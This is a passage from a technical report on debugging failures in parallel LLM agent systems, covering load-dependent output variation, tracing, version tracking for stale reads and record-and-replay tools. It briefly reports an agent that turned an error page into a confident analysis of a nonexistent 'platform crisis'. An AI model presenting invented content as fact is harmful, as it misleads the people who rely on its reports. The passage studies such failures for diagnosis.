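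| Accuracy, 8 at a time | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy, 64 at a time | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy, all at once | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Load changed the text of up to 60 percent of the solutions but had no clear effect on accuracy. About as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The uncertainty on each accuracy figure is about 1.3 percentage points, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. The test also measured single answers, so its results may not apply to an agent that makes many decisions in a row. Still, variation in a model's output doesn't by itself show that the output gets worse under load, so an engineer who blames numerical variation for a failure needs separate evidence that bad actions become more frequent.

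Zhao and colleagues cite a study of hosted models in which the best and worst task scores from repeated runs with fixed settings differed by up to 70 percent. That spread is much larger, but it doesn't show whether a busier server lowers scores. Anthropic's token-selection bug, an actual defect, depended on batch size and did make answers worse.

### What it costs to remove the variation

Batch-invariant kernels add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because they can't adapt to use the whole chip. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with its first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now offer deterministic modes based on this approach.

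Gond and colleagues object that these modes slow down every request on the server. With eleven requests running, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second. When just one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens at normal speed and then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, then continues from the corrected point. Only requests marked as deterministic go through this check, so the rate in the same test was 911.

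CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the standard kernels but controls batch size. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of a fixed size, 256 in their tests, and fills unused places with dummy tokens.

The newest of these systems is Detent, by Xin and colleagues. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch changes. Detent fixes those choices in advance and tunes them for the expected traffic.

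| Remedy | Measured cost | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang | 2.4 to 5.7 times Detent's typical time per token | Slows every request on the server |
| LLM-42 | 2% lower throughput with one deterministic request in eleven | Most requests need repeatable output |
| CoRun | 15 to 324% more throughput than vLLM's deterministic mode, but usually less than standard serving | Few requests are active |
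| Detent | 8 to 11% more time per token than standard serving | Traffic differs from what it was tuned for |

Some of the gap between Detent and the built-in modes comes from tests in which the slower systems' queues kept growing. In two other comparisons, run at loads each system could sustain, the built-in modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent.

The studies differ on how fast LLM-42 is when every request needs repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6 percent slower on the other, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than batch-invariant kernels. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Gond and colleagues tested only an 8-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of tokens LLM-42 had to discard rose from 18 percent on a model of that size to 45 percent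 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts, so a rounding difference may change which parts it uses.

CoRun can be slow when few requests are active, as happens when an orchestrator is waiting for its last slow sub-agent. Nearly all of the 256 places in the batch then hold dummy tokens. In a test with one active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. Detent took up to 4.17 times as long per token when its settings were tuned for another kind of traffic, and Xin and colleagues have not yet tested it on agents.

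All four remedies guarantee the same output only on the same hardware, software version and model setup. They don't control for changes in the outside world. An agent that samples randomly also still needs a fixed seed.

For a diagnosis, the engineer needs repeatable output only during the test, so the cost matters less than the change in speed. A server that takes several times as long per token can change which agent acts first, so if a failure disappears in deterministic mode, the new timing could be responsible. Detent is the better choice because it slows the server less. With the other modes, the engineer should also run the standard server with similar delays added to see whether the failure disappears there too.

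### What a customer of a hosted model can control

Hydari and Iqbal note that a fixed seed usually can't remove the effects of batching in a managed service. The provider controls the server, and most of what the customer can adjust relates to overload.

| | Customer of a hosted model | Team running its own server |
|---|---|---|
| Number and timing of its own requests | Yes | Yes |
| Retries, timeouts and handling of errors | Yes | Yes |
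| Temperature | Where the provider allows it | Yes |
| Other users' requests in the batch | No | Yes |
| Kernels and numerical precision | No | Yes |
| Which server handles a request | No | Yes |

Fifty agents may add little to the total traffic on a large hosted service, so failures caused by load-dependent rounding should follow the provider's busy hours more closely than the number of agents in the swarm. But rate limits usually apply to each customer's account, so a larger swarm reaches them sooner at any hour.

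### Tests that separate the causes

In a normal scaling test, adding agents increases both the number of possible conflicts and the load on every service. An engineer with a private server can separate the two effects by adding background load from a program that sends unrelated requests and can't touch the agents' shared state. These requests should be about as long as the agents' own, since length also affects how the server groups its work.

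The first experiment keeps the number of parallel agents fixed and varies the background load. The engineer might run 20 agents with no background requests, then with 50 and with 200 at a time. If failures become more common, load is contributing to them. The engineer can then find which service is responsible by repeating the test with the extra requests sent only to the model server, and then only to the tools.

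Background load also slows the agents down, but in the conflict formula, slowing everything equally doesn't change the number of conflicts per run. That number depends on $rw$, where $r$ is the rate of conflicting changes and $w$ is the time between reading and acting. If everything takes twice as long, $w$ doubles and $r$ halves, so $rw$ stays the same. An uneven slowdown can change the number of conflicts, for example if the model slows down while people or other programs keep changing the shared state at the usual rate.

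The second experiment varies fan-out while holding the total load fixed. One set of runs could have 50 agents and 10 background requests at a time, and another 4 agents and 56 background requests, with the agents given the same total work in both. If the larger team still fails more often, load on the services is not the main reason, and the engineer should look for conflicts over shared state or poor coordination. Lock contention, like that at Cursor, would also appear in this experiment, because the background program never takes the agents' locks.

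In the third experiment, the agents receive recorded responses from the model and from outside services such as search, while the shared state stays live. The recordings should come from a run that succeeded, because a response from a failed run may already contain the mistake. The engineer delivers them with the delays measured at full load. If the run still fails, the cause is probably timing or the orchestrator's own code, because load can't have altered the content of recorded responses. If it succeeds, the engineer can put back the errors and truncated results from the failed run. A failure then suggests that the agents or the orchestrator handle missing data badly.

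Numerical variation needs a more direct test, which the engineer can do without a full run. The engineer takes the exact input the model received just before a bad action and sends it many times to a quiet server and many times to a busy one, at the production temperature. About 140 requests under each condition give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of the bad action from 5 to 15 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the two rates are similar, load probably doesn't have a large effect at that step.

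| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Failures rise with background load, along with errors or missing results | Overload |
| Failures rise with background load, and the same input leads to the bad action more often on a busy server | Model output that changes with load |
| Failures rise with fan-out while total load stays fixed | Conflicts, locks or poor coordination |
| Failures continue after the background load stops | Metastable overload |

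A customer of a hosted model can run only part of this test. The customer can send the saved input at busy and quiet hours over several days, using response time as a rough measure of the provider's load. Sending extra requests through the same account would mostly test the account's rate limit. A difference between busy and quiet hours would be weaker evidence than a difference on a private server, because the provider may also have changed its software or sent the requests to different machines.

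## Recording a run in enough detail to explain it

The tests so far can narrow a failure down to a conflict, an overload or a change in the model's output. To learn which agents were involved and what each one had read, the engineer needs a detailed record of a failed run. Most agent systems can already produce traces, but these usually leave out the information needed to detect a stale read.

### Traces and spans

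Google's engineers set the pattern for distributed tracing in a 2010 report on Dapper, a system that followed requests through the services that handled them. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times, status, and details such as the model's name. Each span also records the identifier of its parent, the span that started it, so the spans of one run form a tree.

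When one service calls another, it sends the IDs of the trace and the current span with the request. The receiving service uses them to attach its spans to the tree. An orchestrator has to pass these IDs to every sub-agent it starts, or the sub-agent's work will appear as an unrelated trace.

Dapper kept only a sample of its traces, one in 1,024 according to Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026). That is enough to find a slowdown, which recurs and eventually appears in the sample, but it would miss nearly all failed runs.

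### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with software libraries, for collecting traces and other operating data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for operations such as invoking an agent or executing a tool. The attributes for invoking an agent include the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the random seed and the number of tokens. Prompts are recorded only if developers turn that option on.

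The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, including a span for a whole workflow added in v1.41. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that, as of August 21, the repository still marked them as in development and had no official release.

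Products also differ in how closely they follow the standard. When the security company Kovrr gave five coding agents the same task, the share of span attributes with standard names ranged from 5 to 100 percent (*The Three Questions Every AI Telemetry Claim Should Survive*). One agent recorded its token count as "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" and another as "input_tokens", so a search for the first name finds nothing in the second agent's traces and gives no error. An engineer who combines traces from different products should check for mismatched names first.

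The conventions have an attribute for an agent's version, but none for the version of a file or database record that the agent read. Developers can easily add their own attribute for this once they know they need it.

### Why a tree of spans misses a stale read

In the earlier example from Yang and colleagues, agent A writes a call to the function f_A in main.py while agent B renames that function in utils.py. A trace of the run might look like this:

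- Orchestrator splits the task: success
  - Agent A: success
    - Reads utils.py: success
    - Calls the model: success
    - Writes main.py: success
  - Agent B: success
    - Reads utils.py: success
    - Calls the model: success
    - Writes utils.py: success

The parent links show which agent called which. Both agents have the orchestrator as their parent, but nothing connects B's write to A's read, because neither agent called the other. The tree would have the same shape if A had started after B finished and A had read the new name.

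Timestamps help, but they don't always show which version of a file an agent read. If A has its own copy of the repository, or its tool returns a cached copy, A can read utils.py after B's change and still get the old file. A less serious problem is that clocks on different machines can disagree, which rarely matters when events are many seconds apart.

### Happens-before order and version numbers

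In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. Event $a$ happens before event $b$, written $a \rightarrow b$, in three cases:

1. The same process performs both, and $a$ comes first.
2. $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt.
3. There is some event $c$ such that $a \rightarrow c$ and $c \rightarrow b$.

If neither event happens before the other, they are concurrent, and neither could have influenced the other.

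Shared files fit this definition if writing a version counts as sending a message and reading that version counts as receiving it. Suppose both agents read version 7 of utils.py, and B then writes version 8. No chain of events leads from B's write to A's write of main.py, so B's new name could not have influenced A's code. If A had read version 8 and still called f_A, such a chain would exist, and the fault would lie in A's reasoning. The two cases need different repairs, but an ordinary trace doesn't show which one occurred.

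Version numbers reduce this to a comparison. For each action $i$ and each item $x$ that it relies on, let $v_i(x)$ be the version the agent last read and $c_i(x)$ the current version when the action takes effect. The agent acted on a stale read if

$$v_i(x) < c_i(x).$$

The same comparison finds lost updates when $x$ is the item that the agent overwrites.

Happens-before order is less informative for agents than for ordinary programs. A line of code uses a few known variables, but an agent's context holds everything it has read, and any of it could have influenced the next action. Happens-before order is therefore more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying the right one.

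Many shared systems already label their versions. Git gives each commit an identifier, and Kubernetes gives each object a resource version. For plain files, the recorder can keep a counter that goes up with each write. Lists need versions too, or the record won't show when an agent relied on an old list of services, as in the canary incident.

A single shell command can read hundreds of files, and the recorder may not be able to identify them. In that case, it can save the revision of the whole repository. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey, recommends storing such checkpoints alongside traces.

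### What the record should contain

The table shows a record of agent A's write to main.py, with invented times and numbers.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Run, agent and event number | Run 31, agent A, event 12 | Detecting missing entries |
| Orchestrator's decision | A adds a feature, B tidies utils.py | Checking whether the tasks overlapped |
| Exact prompt | Full text, including version 7 of utils.py | Repeating the model call |
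| Model and settings | Model version, temperature 1.0, seed if available | Repeating the model call |
| Tool arguments and result | New text of main.py; success | Checking what the agent did |
| Versions read | utils.py 7, main.py 3 | Finding stale reads |
| Version written | main.py 4 | Finding lost updates |
| Current versions at the write | utils.py 8, main.py 3 | Comparing with the versions read |
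| Retries | None | Detecting overload or duplicate actions |
| Queueing time | 2.1 seconds for the model, none for the tool | Checking whether load lengthened the gap |
| Start and end of the write | 10:01:10.2 to 10:01:10.3 | Comparing with other services' logs |

The versions of utils.py differ, so A acted on a stale read. The entry for version 8 identifies agent B and its event number, so the engineer can go directly to the rename. If the shared system keeps its own history, the engineer can add the current versions afterwards, and the recorder doesn't have to look them up during the run.

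Each tool call should have one entry written before it starts and another when its result arrives. Jarmak distinguishes between sending an action, its effect on the outside system, and saving its result. If an agent crashes between the two entries, the record shows an action with an unknown outcome. If the only entry were written at the end, the record would not show the action at all.

An engineer can record every prompt in little space by saving only the text added at each step. An agent's prompt grows with each step because it includes the earlier steps. If each of 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens, saving the full prompt every time takes about 20 million tokens per agent, or roughly 4 gigabytes for fifty agents. Saving only the new text takes about 40 megabytes for all fifty. The engineer can still rebuild each prompt, as long as the record shows when the system shortened or summarized earlier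 text.

### How much traces reveal about faults

Some newer tools record more of what passes between agents. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues describe llmmas-otel, which adds OpenTelemetry traces to an existing multi-agent system. It records one span when a message is sent and another when it is received, with both agents' identifiers, a preview of the message and a hash (a short fingerprint of the text). An engineer could use these to find a correction that arrived too late. The tool doesn't record versions of shared files, so it would not reveal the stale read in the example.

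llmmas-otel can also inject faults, and Seyedghorban and colleagues used this to test how delays spread. They ran 30 programming tasks five times each with no fault, with a one-second delay in a model call, and with a one-second delay in a message. In a simple team of two agents, the delays lengthened the run by an average of 1.05 and 1.30 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system, the averages were 48 and 59 seconds, although the medians were only 14 and 7.

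A one-second pause can't add 48 seconds unless it changes what the agents do next. Some of the difference may also be ordinary variation, since ChatDev's runs can differ even without a fault. The researchers don't report how much they differ.

AgentTelemetry, a Python package by Krishna Chaitanya Balusu, has nine kinds of span, including delegation and memory spans. According to its documentation, it detected all eight types of fault in its tests, such as endless retries, circular delegation and runaway costs. None of the eight is a conflict over shared state, and most leave an obvious sign such as a repeated call or a high token count. Balusu's 2026 paper on the package covered 14 types of fault, five sets of trace data and 2,940 configurations. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that Balusu's paper compared which faults each set of data could expose, not how well different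 methods found them.

Detecting a failure may take much less information than finding its origin. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 traces of simple workflows, 216 of them with a fault. In each faulty run, one component chose a valid reference to the wrong record, later steps updated that record without errors, and a final check failed. In 72 of these runs, the fault involved an outdated reference. Zhu and Pu then tested whether five models could detect the failure and identify the step where it began.

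| Data in the trace | Detection score (F1) | Origin found |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.3 to 100% | 33.8 to 97.2% |
| Only fields that fit OpenTelemetry's generic conventions | 99.5 to 100% | At most 0.5% |

The F1 score accounts for both missed failures and false alarms. With the restricted data, 99 percent of the models' answers identified the step where the symptom appeared as the cause. That data left out optional content such as prompts, so a team that records this content would have more information for diagnosis.

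When Zhu and Pu removed only the field that recorded the component's chosen reference, every model's accuracy at finding the origin fell to zero. The drop was this large partly because the study used pairs of faulty traces that were identical without this field, so no method could have averaged more than 50 percent.

Removing tool inputs and state changes, including memory versions, did much less harm, and accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 percent. Versions can still be necessary, however. Here the fault lay in a choice that the trace recorded elsewhere, but an agent that makes a stale read doesn't choose the old version, so the trace shows which version it read only if the recorder saves it.

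Real traces are harder to interpret than artificial ones. In 218 traces of natural failures from three public systems, the best of the five models found the decisive step 24 percent of the time with full data, and no model found it in any trace when the content was hidden. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected ten kinds of fault into five applications with three to five agents each. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right kind of fault in 24.8 percent of faulty runs, compared with about 9 percent for guessing. It located the responsible component in 31 percent, though it had found the origin in 84.7 percent of Zhu and Pu's artificial traces.

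Traces are hard to diagnose partly because they are long. The median trace in Zhang and colleagues' study had about 108,000 tokens, and the longest had about 638,000. Reducing each span to one line cut the cost of diagnosis from $16.45 to $1.91 without lowering the model's top-choice accuracy. Comparison with a fault-free run of the same task also helped with some faults. It raised detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points for Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. Engineers should therefore keep some successful runs for comparison.

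No benchmark appears to test whether recorded versions make real stale reads easier to find. Zhao, Li and colleagues note that labeled failures of this kind don't exist at scale, so they created some by editing the dependencies in recorded runs. Detectors found only 6 to 12 percent of them at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The researchers don't count this result as evidence, because the edits left a marker that a trivial rule could find.

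### Delays and missing entries

Logging in the background limits the probe effect, but it can lose entries, and the losses may depend on fan-out.

AutoAgents, an agent framework, shows how this could happen. By default it holds up to 2,048 spans in a queue, sends them in batches of up to 512, and allows 30 seconds to send each batch. Suppose fifty agents in one program each produce two spans a second, and the trace server stops responding for 30 seconds. They produce 3,000 spans in that time. If the program discards new spans when the queue is full, as OpenTelemetry's standard batching does, it loses about 950. With four agents, the program would produce only 240 and lose none.

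One solution is for the agent to write each entry's event number, times and versions to a local file before it continues, which adds little delay, while a background process saves the long prompts and results. A missing event number reveals a lost entry. The numbers also restore the order of each agent's events, and the versions help order different agents' events on the same shared item.

The recorder can also sit in a gateway that all tool calls pass through. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes this for systems whose agents use different software or can't be trusted to log their own actions. The gateway saves the basic facts of each call even if it can't add further details. But it would miss files that an agent reads directly, and a slow gateway could make the agents wait for each other.

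### Private data in prompts

Full prompts contain whatever the agents have read, which can include customer records and passwords. AgentTelemetry, like OpenTelemetry, leaves out prompts by default. But hiding content can remove the evidence, as it did in Zhu and Pu's tests. A hash is only a partial substitute, since it shows whether two agents received the same text but not what the text was.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production safety system that keeps prompts out of routine monitoring data. When the system retains content for debugging, it keeps only a sample or removes sensitive parts, restricts access, and deletes the content after a fixed period. For a swarm, the engineer could keep version numbers and times for much longer than prompts, which are much more likely to contain private information.

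### Choosing which runs to keep

Suppose a system completes 10,000 runs, 50 of them fail, and a check on the final state detects 40 of the failures. At 40 megabytes per run, the main choices compare as follows:

| Method | Runs kept | Failed runs among them | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 10,000 | 50 | 400 GB |
| Keep a random 1 percent | 100 | 0.5 on average | 4 GB |
| Keep a temporary buffer and save it when the check fails | 40 | 40 | 1.6 GB |

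Keeping everything is reasonable during a diagnosis. The earlier comparison of five kinds of observation, with 26 runs of each, would take only about 5 gigabytes, though the arm with passive recording may capture less detail. In production, the buffer is usually the better choice. It also limits how much private data is stored, because the system deletes most prompts from successful runs. A small random sample of successful runs can be kept for comparison.

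The buffer has to record each event before it can discard it, so it doesn't reduce the probe effect. It also has to cover enough time, since a buffer of the last ten minutes would lose a read from three hours earlier. The engineer can avoid this by keeping the short entries for the whole run and discarding only the older long texts. Even if the read is lost, the agent's latest prompts will often still contain the old value.

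### Wrong results without any errors

A buffer that saves runs only when a span contains an error would miss many of the failures that matter here. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-v4-pro included the right fault among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 runs where a tool returned an error, but in only 4 of 25 with corrupted tool output and 1 of 25 where a safety check wrongly let a request through. The last two faults can leave a trace that looks normal.

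*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines 22 silent failures in an agent system that ran continuously. It introduces the term "fail-plausible" for cases where a system turns an internal error into believable but false output. In one case, an agent received an error page and wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" that didn't exist. People reading the output as ordinary users discovered about 70 percent of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks missed most of the incidents.

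A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to automate that reading. Five fixed rules checked the text for signs such as error codes. If a rule matched, a language model judged the output and had to quote its evidence exactly. In a test, the rules caught all six known examples but none of four new patterns. Sixteen of 24 labeled incidents left no sign in the output that such a monitor could find. The monitor flagged nothing in 12 days of live use, so its accuracy in production is unknown. Both studies cover a single system, and its developer conducted them.

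A monitor that reads only the output would probably miss many stale reads too, because a call to f_A looks like normal code. Comparing versions works even when the output looks normal, but it would flag many harmless differences, like the reworded plan in Khan's experiments. It is therefore more useful for explaining a run that failed the final check than as an alarm. For fail-plausible outputs, the engineer can compare the raw result of each tool call with what the agent wrote about it, but only if the record contains both.

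## Replaying a recorded failure

A good record can show that agent A wrote main.py from an old version of utils.py. The engineer may still want to stop the run just before that write, look at what A had in its context and see what happens if they change something. Restarting the task rarely leads back to the same point, because the model samples different tokens and the agents act in a different order. Record and replay avoids this by saving every unpredictable input during a run, then supplying the same inputs when the engineer runs it again.

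### How rr replays an ordinary program

Developers at Mozilla built a Linux debugger called rr to catch rare test failures in the Firefox browser. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that the same instructions with the same data give the same results. It therefore only has to save what enters the program from outside and the exact points at which one thread stopped and another took over. Most of the outside data comes from system calls, which are requests the program makes to the operating system, for example to read a file.

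During replay, the program's own instructions run again but most system calls don't. When the program reads a file, rr supplies the bytes that the program received during recording.

Threads on different processor cores can use the same memory at almost the same moment, and recording which came first adds a lot of overhead. rr avoids this by running only one thread at a time. The order of memory accesses then depends only on the switches between threads, which rr records.

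This works well for programs that do little in parallel. On four of the five workloads that O'Callahan and colleagues tested, recording took 1.49 to 1.79 times as long as a normal run. The fifth, which compiled a program with up to eight parallel jobs, took 7.85 times as long to record and 11.93 times as long to replay. Agents that compile and test code in parallel on one machine would probably slow down similarly.

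Running one thread at a time also has a strong probe effect. A race can still appear under rr if a thread switch happens at the right point, but faults that depend on when one core's memory writes become visible to another can't appear. *OmniLink* (2026), which used rr to debug several concurrent systems, reports the same limitation.

Other faults are possible under rr but hard to trigger. In *Introducing rr Chaos Mode*, O'Callahan (2016) described a bug that he already understood but could not reproduce in thousands of runs under rr. For the bug to appear, one thread had to stall while another waited half a second for a timeout, but rr's normal scheduler always ran a thread if it was the only one able to run. He added a "chaos mode" that sometimes holds threads back at random.

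An engineer at MongoDB later tried rr on the company's intermittent test failures, and O'Callahan (2019) published the counts in *Experimental Data On Reproducing Intermittent MongoDB Test Failures With rr Chaos Mode*. Two of the failures never appeared in 1,000 runs without rr or in 1,000 runs under ordinary rr, but appeared 191 and 97 times in chaos mode. Since they didn't appear without rr either, ordinary rr may not have been hiding them. A third failure appeared 54 times without rr and 96 times with it, so serializing the threads can evidently make a failure more common as well as less common. Exact replay only helps once the recorder has captured a failing run.

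### How much a replay has to reproduce

Recording less is cheaper, but the replay may then show a different run. In *Debug Determinism*, Zamfir, Altekar and colleagues (2011) compared the guarantees that replay tools offer:

| Guarantee | What the replay has in common with the original run |
|---|---|
| Value determinism | Every value the program read from or wrote to memory |
| Output determinism | The output |
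| Failure determinism | The final failure |
| Debug determinism | The failure and its root cause |

Suppose a faulty program adds 2 and 2 and prints 5. A replay guaranteed to reproduce only the output could show the program adding 1 and 4, for which 5 is the correct answer. Or suppose a server drops messages because of a race condition. A replay guaranteed to reproduce only the failure could show messages lost to network congestion, and the developer might conclude there was nothing to fix.

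Zamfir and colleagues proposed debug determinism as the goal and tried it on a real bug in the Hypertable database. When several clients loaded data at once, thousands of rows vanished without an error because a range of rows could move to another server while the original server was still saving a row in that range. They suggested recording only the code that manages where data goes, which runs less often than the code that handles the data itself. They estimated that this would add slightly more overhead than the lightest recording methods and still reproduce the cause. The estimate is preliminary because they checked that the cause lay in the recorded code but did not perform the replay.

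Rerunning an agent task until it fails provides failure determinism at best, meaning that it reproduces the same failure but not necessarily the same cause. For example, part of the result might be missing because of a lost update in one run and a failed search in the next.

### Recording agents at the call boundary

The trade-off is much easier for agents because nearly all their unpredictable inputs are model responses and tool results, which are small and usually arrive seconds apart. The code between model and tool calls is mostly deterministic, so a recorder can save only the calls. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) took a similar approach for the Servo browser engine, recording messages between threads instead of every system call.

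In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) found that saving one of an agent's calls in memory took a median of 23 microseconds. At that rate, recording fifty agents that made 400 calls each would add about half a second in total, spread over the whole run.

The replay tool also needs a rule for choosing which saved response to return. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up a model response by a hash of the entire request, and a tool response by the tool's name and a hash of its arguments. But if an agent reads utils.py before and after another agent changes it, the two calls return different results despite having the same name and arguments. A recorder for parallel agents should therefore also save each call's position in its agent's run.

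### How SymTrace replays a multi-agent run

SymTrace, which Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Repair or Resample?*, replays a failed run up to a chosen step and then lets the agents continue live. It works as follows:

1. While the agents run normally, SymTrace intercepts each call to a model or tool. It saves the request, the result and the call's position in a boundary log, $R$.
2. It links the events in a dependency graph, $G$, which shows which events used data from earlier ones or depended on their decisions.
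3. It saves the order in which the events occurred, $O$. The graph alone is not enough, because parallel work can usually happen in several orders that all fit the same graph.
4. It stores these with the task $T$, the initial state $s_0$ and the configuration $c$:

$$S = \langle T, s_0, c, G, O, R \rangle.$$

5. To replay the run, it restarts the original system and compares each new call with the next one in the log. If the position and the content of the request both match, SymTrace returns the saved result without contacting the model or tool. If either differs, the replay stops and reports the first difference.
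6. At the chosen step, it stops returning saved results. It can add guidance to the prompt at that step, and all later calls go to the live model and tools.

A program under rr can't make this last switch, because rr doesn't reopen the files and connections that the program would need to continue.

### What replay reproduced in 536 failures

Luan and colleagues ran 200 web tasks on each of three agent frameworks, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the model. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. For each failure, three annotators independently marked the earliest step at which someone could have corrected the error, and a fourth made the final choice.

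The researchers then tried to reproduce each failure three times by rerunning the task and three times by replaying the run up to the marked step. A language model judged whether the same failure had occurred.

| Method | Attempts that reproduced the failure | Failures reproduced in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the task | 67.97% | 41.42% |
| Replaying to the marked step | 80.78% | 52.43% |

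These percentages imply that 309 of the 1,608 replays did not reproduce the failure, and that these misses were spread over 255 failures. So at least 509 of the 536 failures appeared in one or more of their three replays. An engineer who knows the right step and replays to it a few times will usually see the failure again.

All 6,159 replayed steps matched the originals, so the steps did not cause the misses. Luan and colleagues give three other reasons.

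In 71 percent of the failures, the marked step came so early that SymTrace could replay only two or three steps before it. Its advantage over rerunning was 9.8 percentage points in these cases, 17.8 points with four to eight replayed steps, and 25.7 points with nine or more. This increase is encouraging for long unsupervised runs, although nine steps is very few for an agent that works for hours.

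The marked step and everything after it also ran live. In one case, three replays with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers, even though the temperature was zero. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the replayed one with a rate-limit error.

Finally, a check of 72 judgments found five clear errors, and in all five the judge had missed a genuine reproduction. The true rate for replay may therefore be a few points higher than 80.78 percent.

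### Retries and targeted repairs

In the same study, up to three complete reruns repaired 6.90 percent of the failures. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 4.29 percent, and asking them to consider a critic's advice repaired 3.73 percent.

A targeted method repaired 20.15 percent of failures with one attempt each. It looked for symptoms such as repeated actions or ignored errors, replayed the run up to the suspicious step, and added a note about the symptom to the prompt. Replaying up to a random step and adding a generic note repaired only 3.73 percent, so replay alone doesn't explain the improvement. The study did not test whether the choice of step or the content of the note mattered more.

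Some retries succeeded without fixing the original failure. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. Neither the original run nor a rerun found the weather records, but the rerun guessed 30 percent from general patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. In a system like this, one successful run after a code change is very weak evidence that the change worked.

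### Chronicle and tests of a changed tool

SymTrace runs everything live after the chosen step. Chronicle lets the developer choose any set of calls to run live and returns saved results for the others. Chawla and Koul call this method cut-point replay.

In one Chronicle example, an agent receives a request to sell about $1,000 of stock but reads the number as 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a limit to the order tool. To test the limit, Chronicle replays the model's recorded mistake and runs the new tool live. The test passes if the tool blocks the order. A test that used saved results for every call would never run the new tool, so it couldn't show whether the limit worked.

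An engineer could test a repair for a stale read in the same way. The replay would return agent A's recorded decision to write main.py, so the model wouldn't have to make the same mistake again. A revised write tool would then run against a copy of the repository in which utils.py had already changed. If the tool compares versions, it should reject the write.

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents they constructed themselves, each with three steps and a simulated model. The tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the repair in all six. This shows the mechanism works, but not how well it would handle real failures.

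Chronicle doesn't yet record concurrent tool calls, which limits its use for parallel agents. It also looks up saved results by the call's name and how many times that call has occurred, so it would miss a change in order that left those counts the same. In the canary incident, agent A's listing of the services and agent B's creation of the canary could swap places without changing either count, and their order decided whether A saw the canary in time.

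### Durable execution

Some teams already have a form of replay in their crash-recovery software. A durable-execution engine saves the result of each completed step so that a program can resume after its machine fails.

Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as an example. The program looks up the distance to the customer, waits thirty minutes and sends a bill. If it crashes during the wait, another machine reruns the code from the start. When the code reaches the distance lookup, Temporal supplies the saved answer. After the saved history ends, the program resumes normal execution.

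This works only if the code requests the same steps in the same order each time. In another of Temporal's examples, the program draws a random number to decide whether to wait. It draws 84 the first time and waits, then draws 14 during replay and tries to skip it. The replay can't continue because the request no longer matches the history. The usual solution is to make anything unpredictable, including a model call, a separate step whose result the engine saves. Mistral AI documents the same rule for its workflow engine.

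DBOS, a similar engine, also promotes this mechanism for debugging. Its *AI Agents Do Weird Things (and what to do about it)* describes how a developer can copy a failed run up to a chosen step, change the prompt or code there, and continue live. This is close to what SymTrace does, but DBOS gives no figures for how often the failure returns. Only the steps before the chosen one are certain to match the original run, and SymTrace's results suggest the chosen step will sometimes turn out differently.

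Recovery and diagnosis also need different information about parallel work. DBOS's *Workflows* explains that a program can reserve positions for parallel steps in advance. DBOS then stores each step at its reserved position, regardless of when the step started. This makes recovery reliable, but it could mislead an engineer who reads the positions as the order of events, as with LangGraph's conversation record. Temporal's history preserves more of the real timing because it records the start and completion of each step separately. With either engine, an engineer still needs the version numbers of shared files.

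| Tool | Built for | How it matches the replay to the record | Main difficulty with parallel agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| rr | Debugging ordinary programs | Exact instructions and thread switches | Runs one thread at a time |
| SymTrace | Studying agent failures and repairs | Position and content of each call | Doesn't control which agent runs next |
| Chronicle | Testing code changes | Name and count of each call | Doesn't record concurrent tool calls |
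| Temporal | Recovering from crashes | Sequence of requested steps | Code must request steps in a fixed order |
| DBOS | Recovering from crashes | Position of each step | Positions can differ from the real order |

### Restoring files, models and prompts

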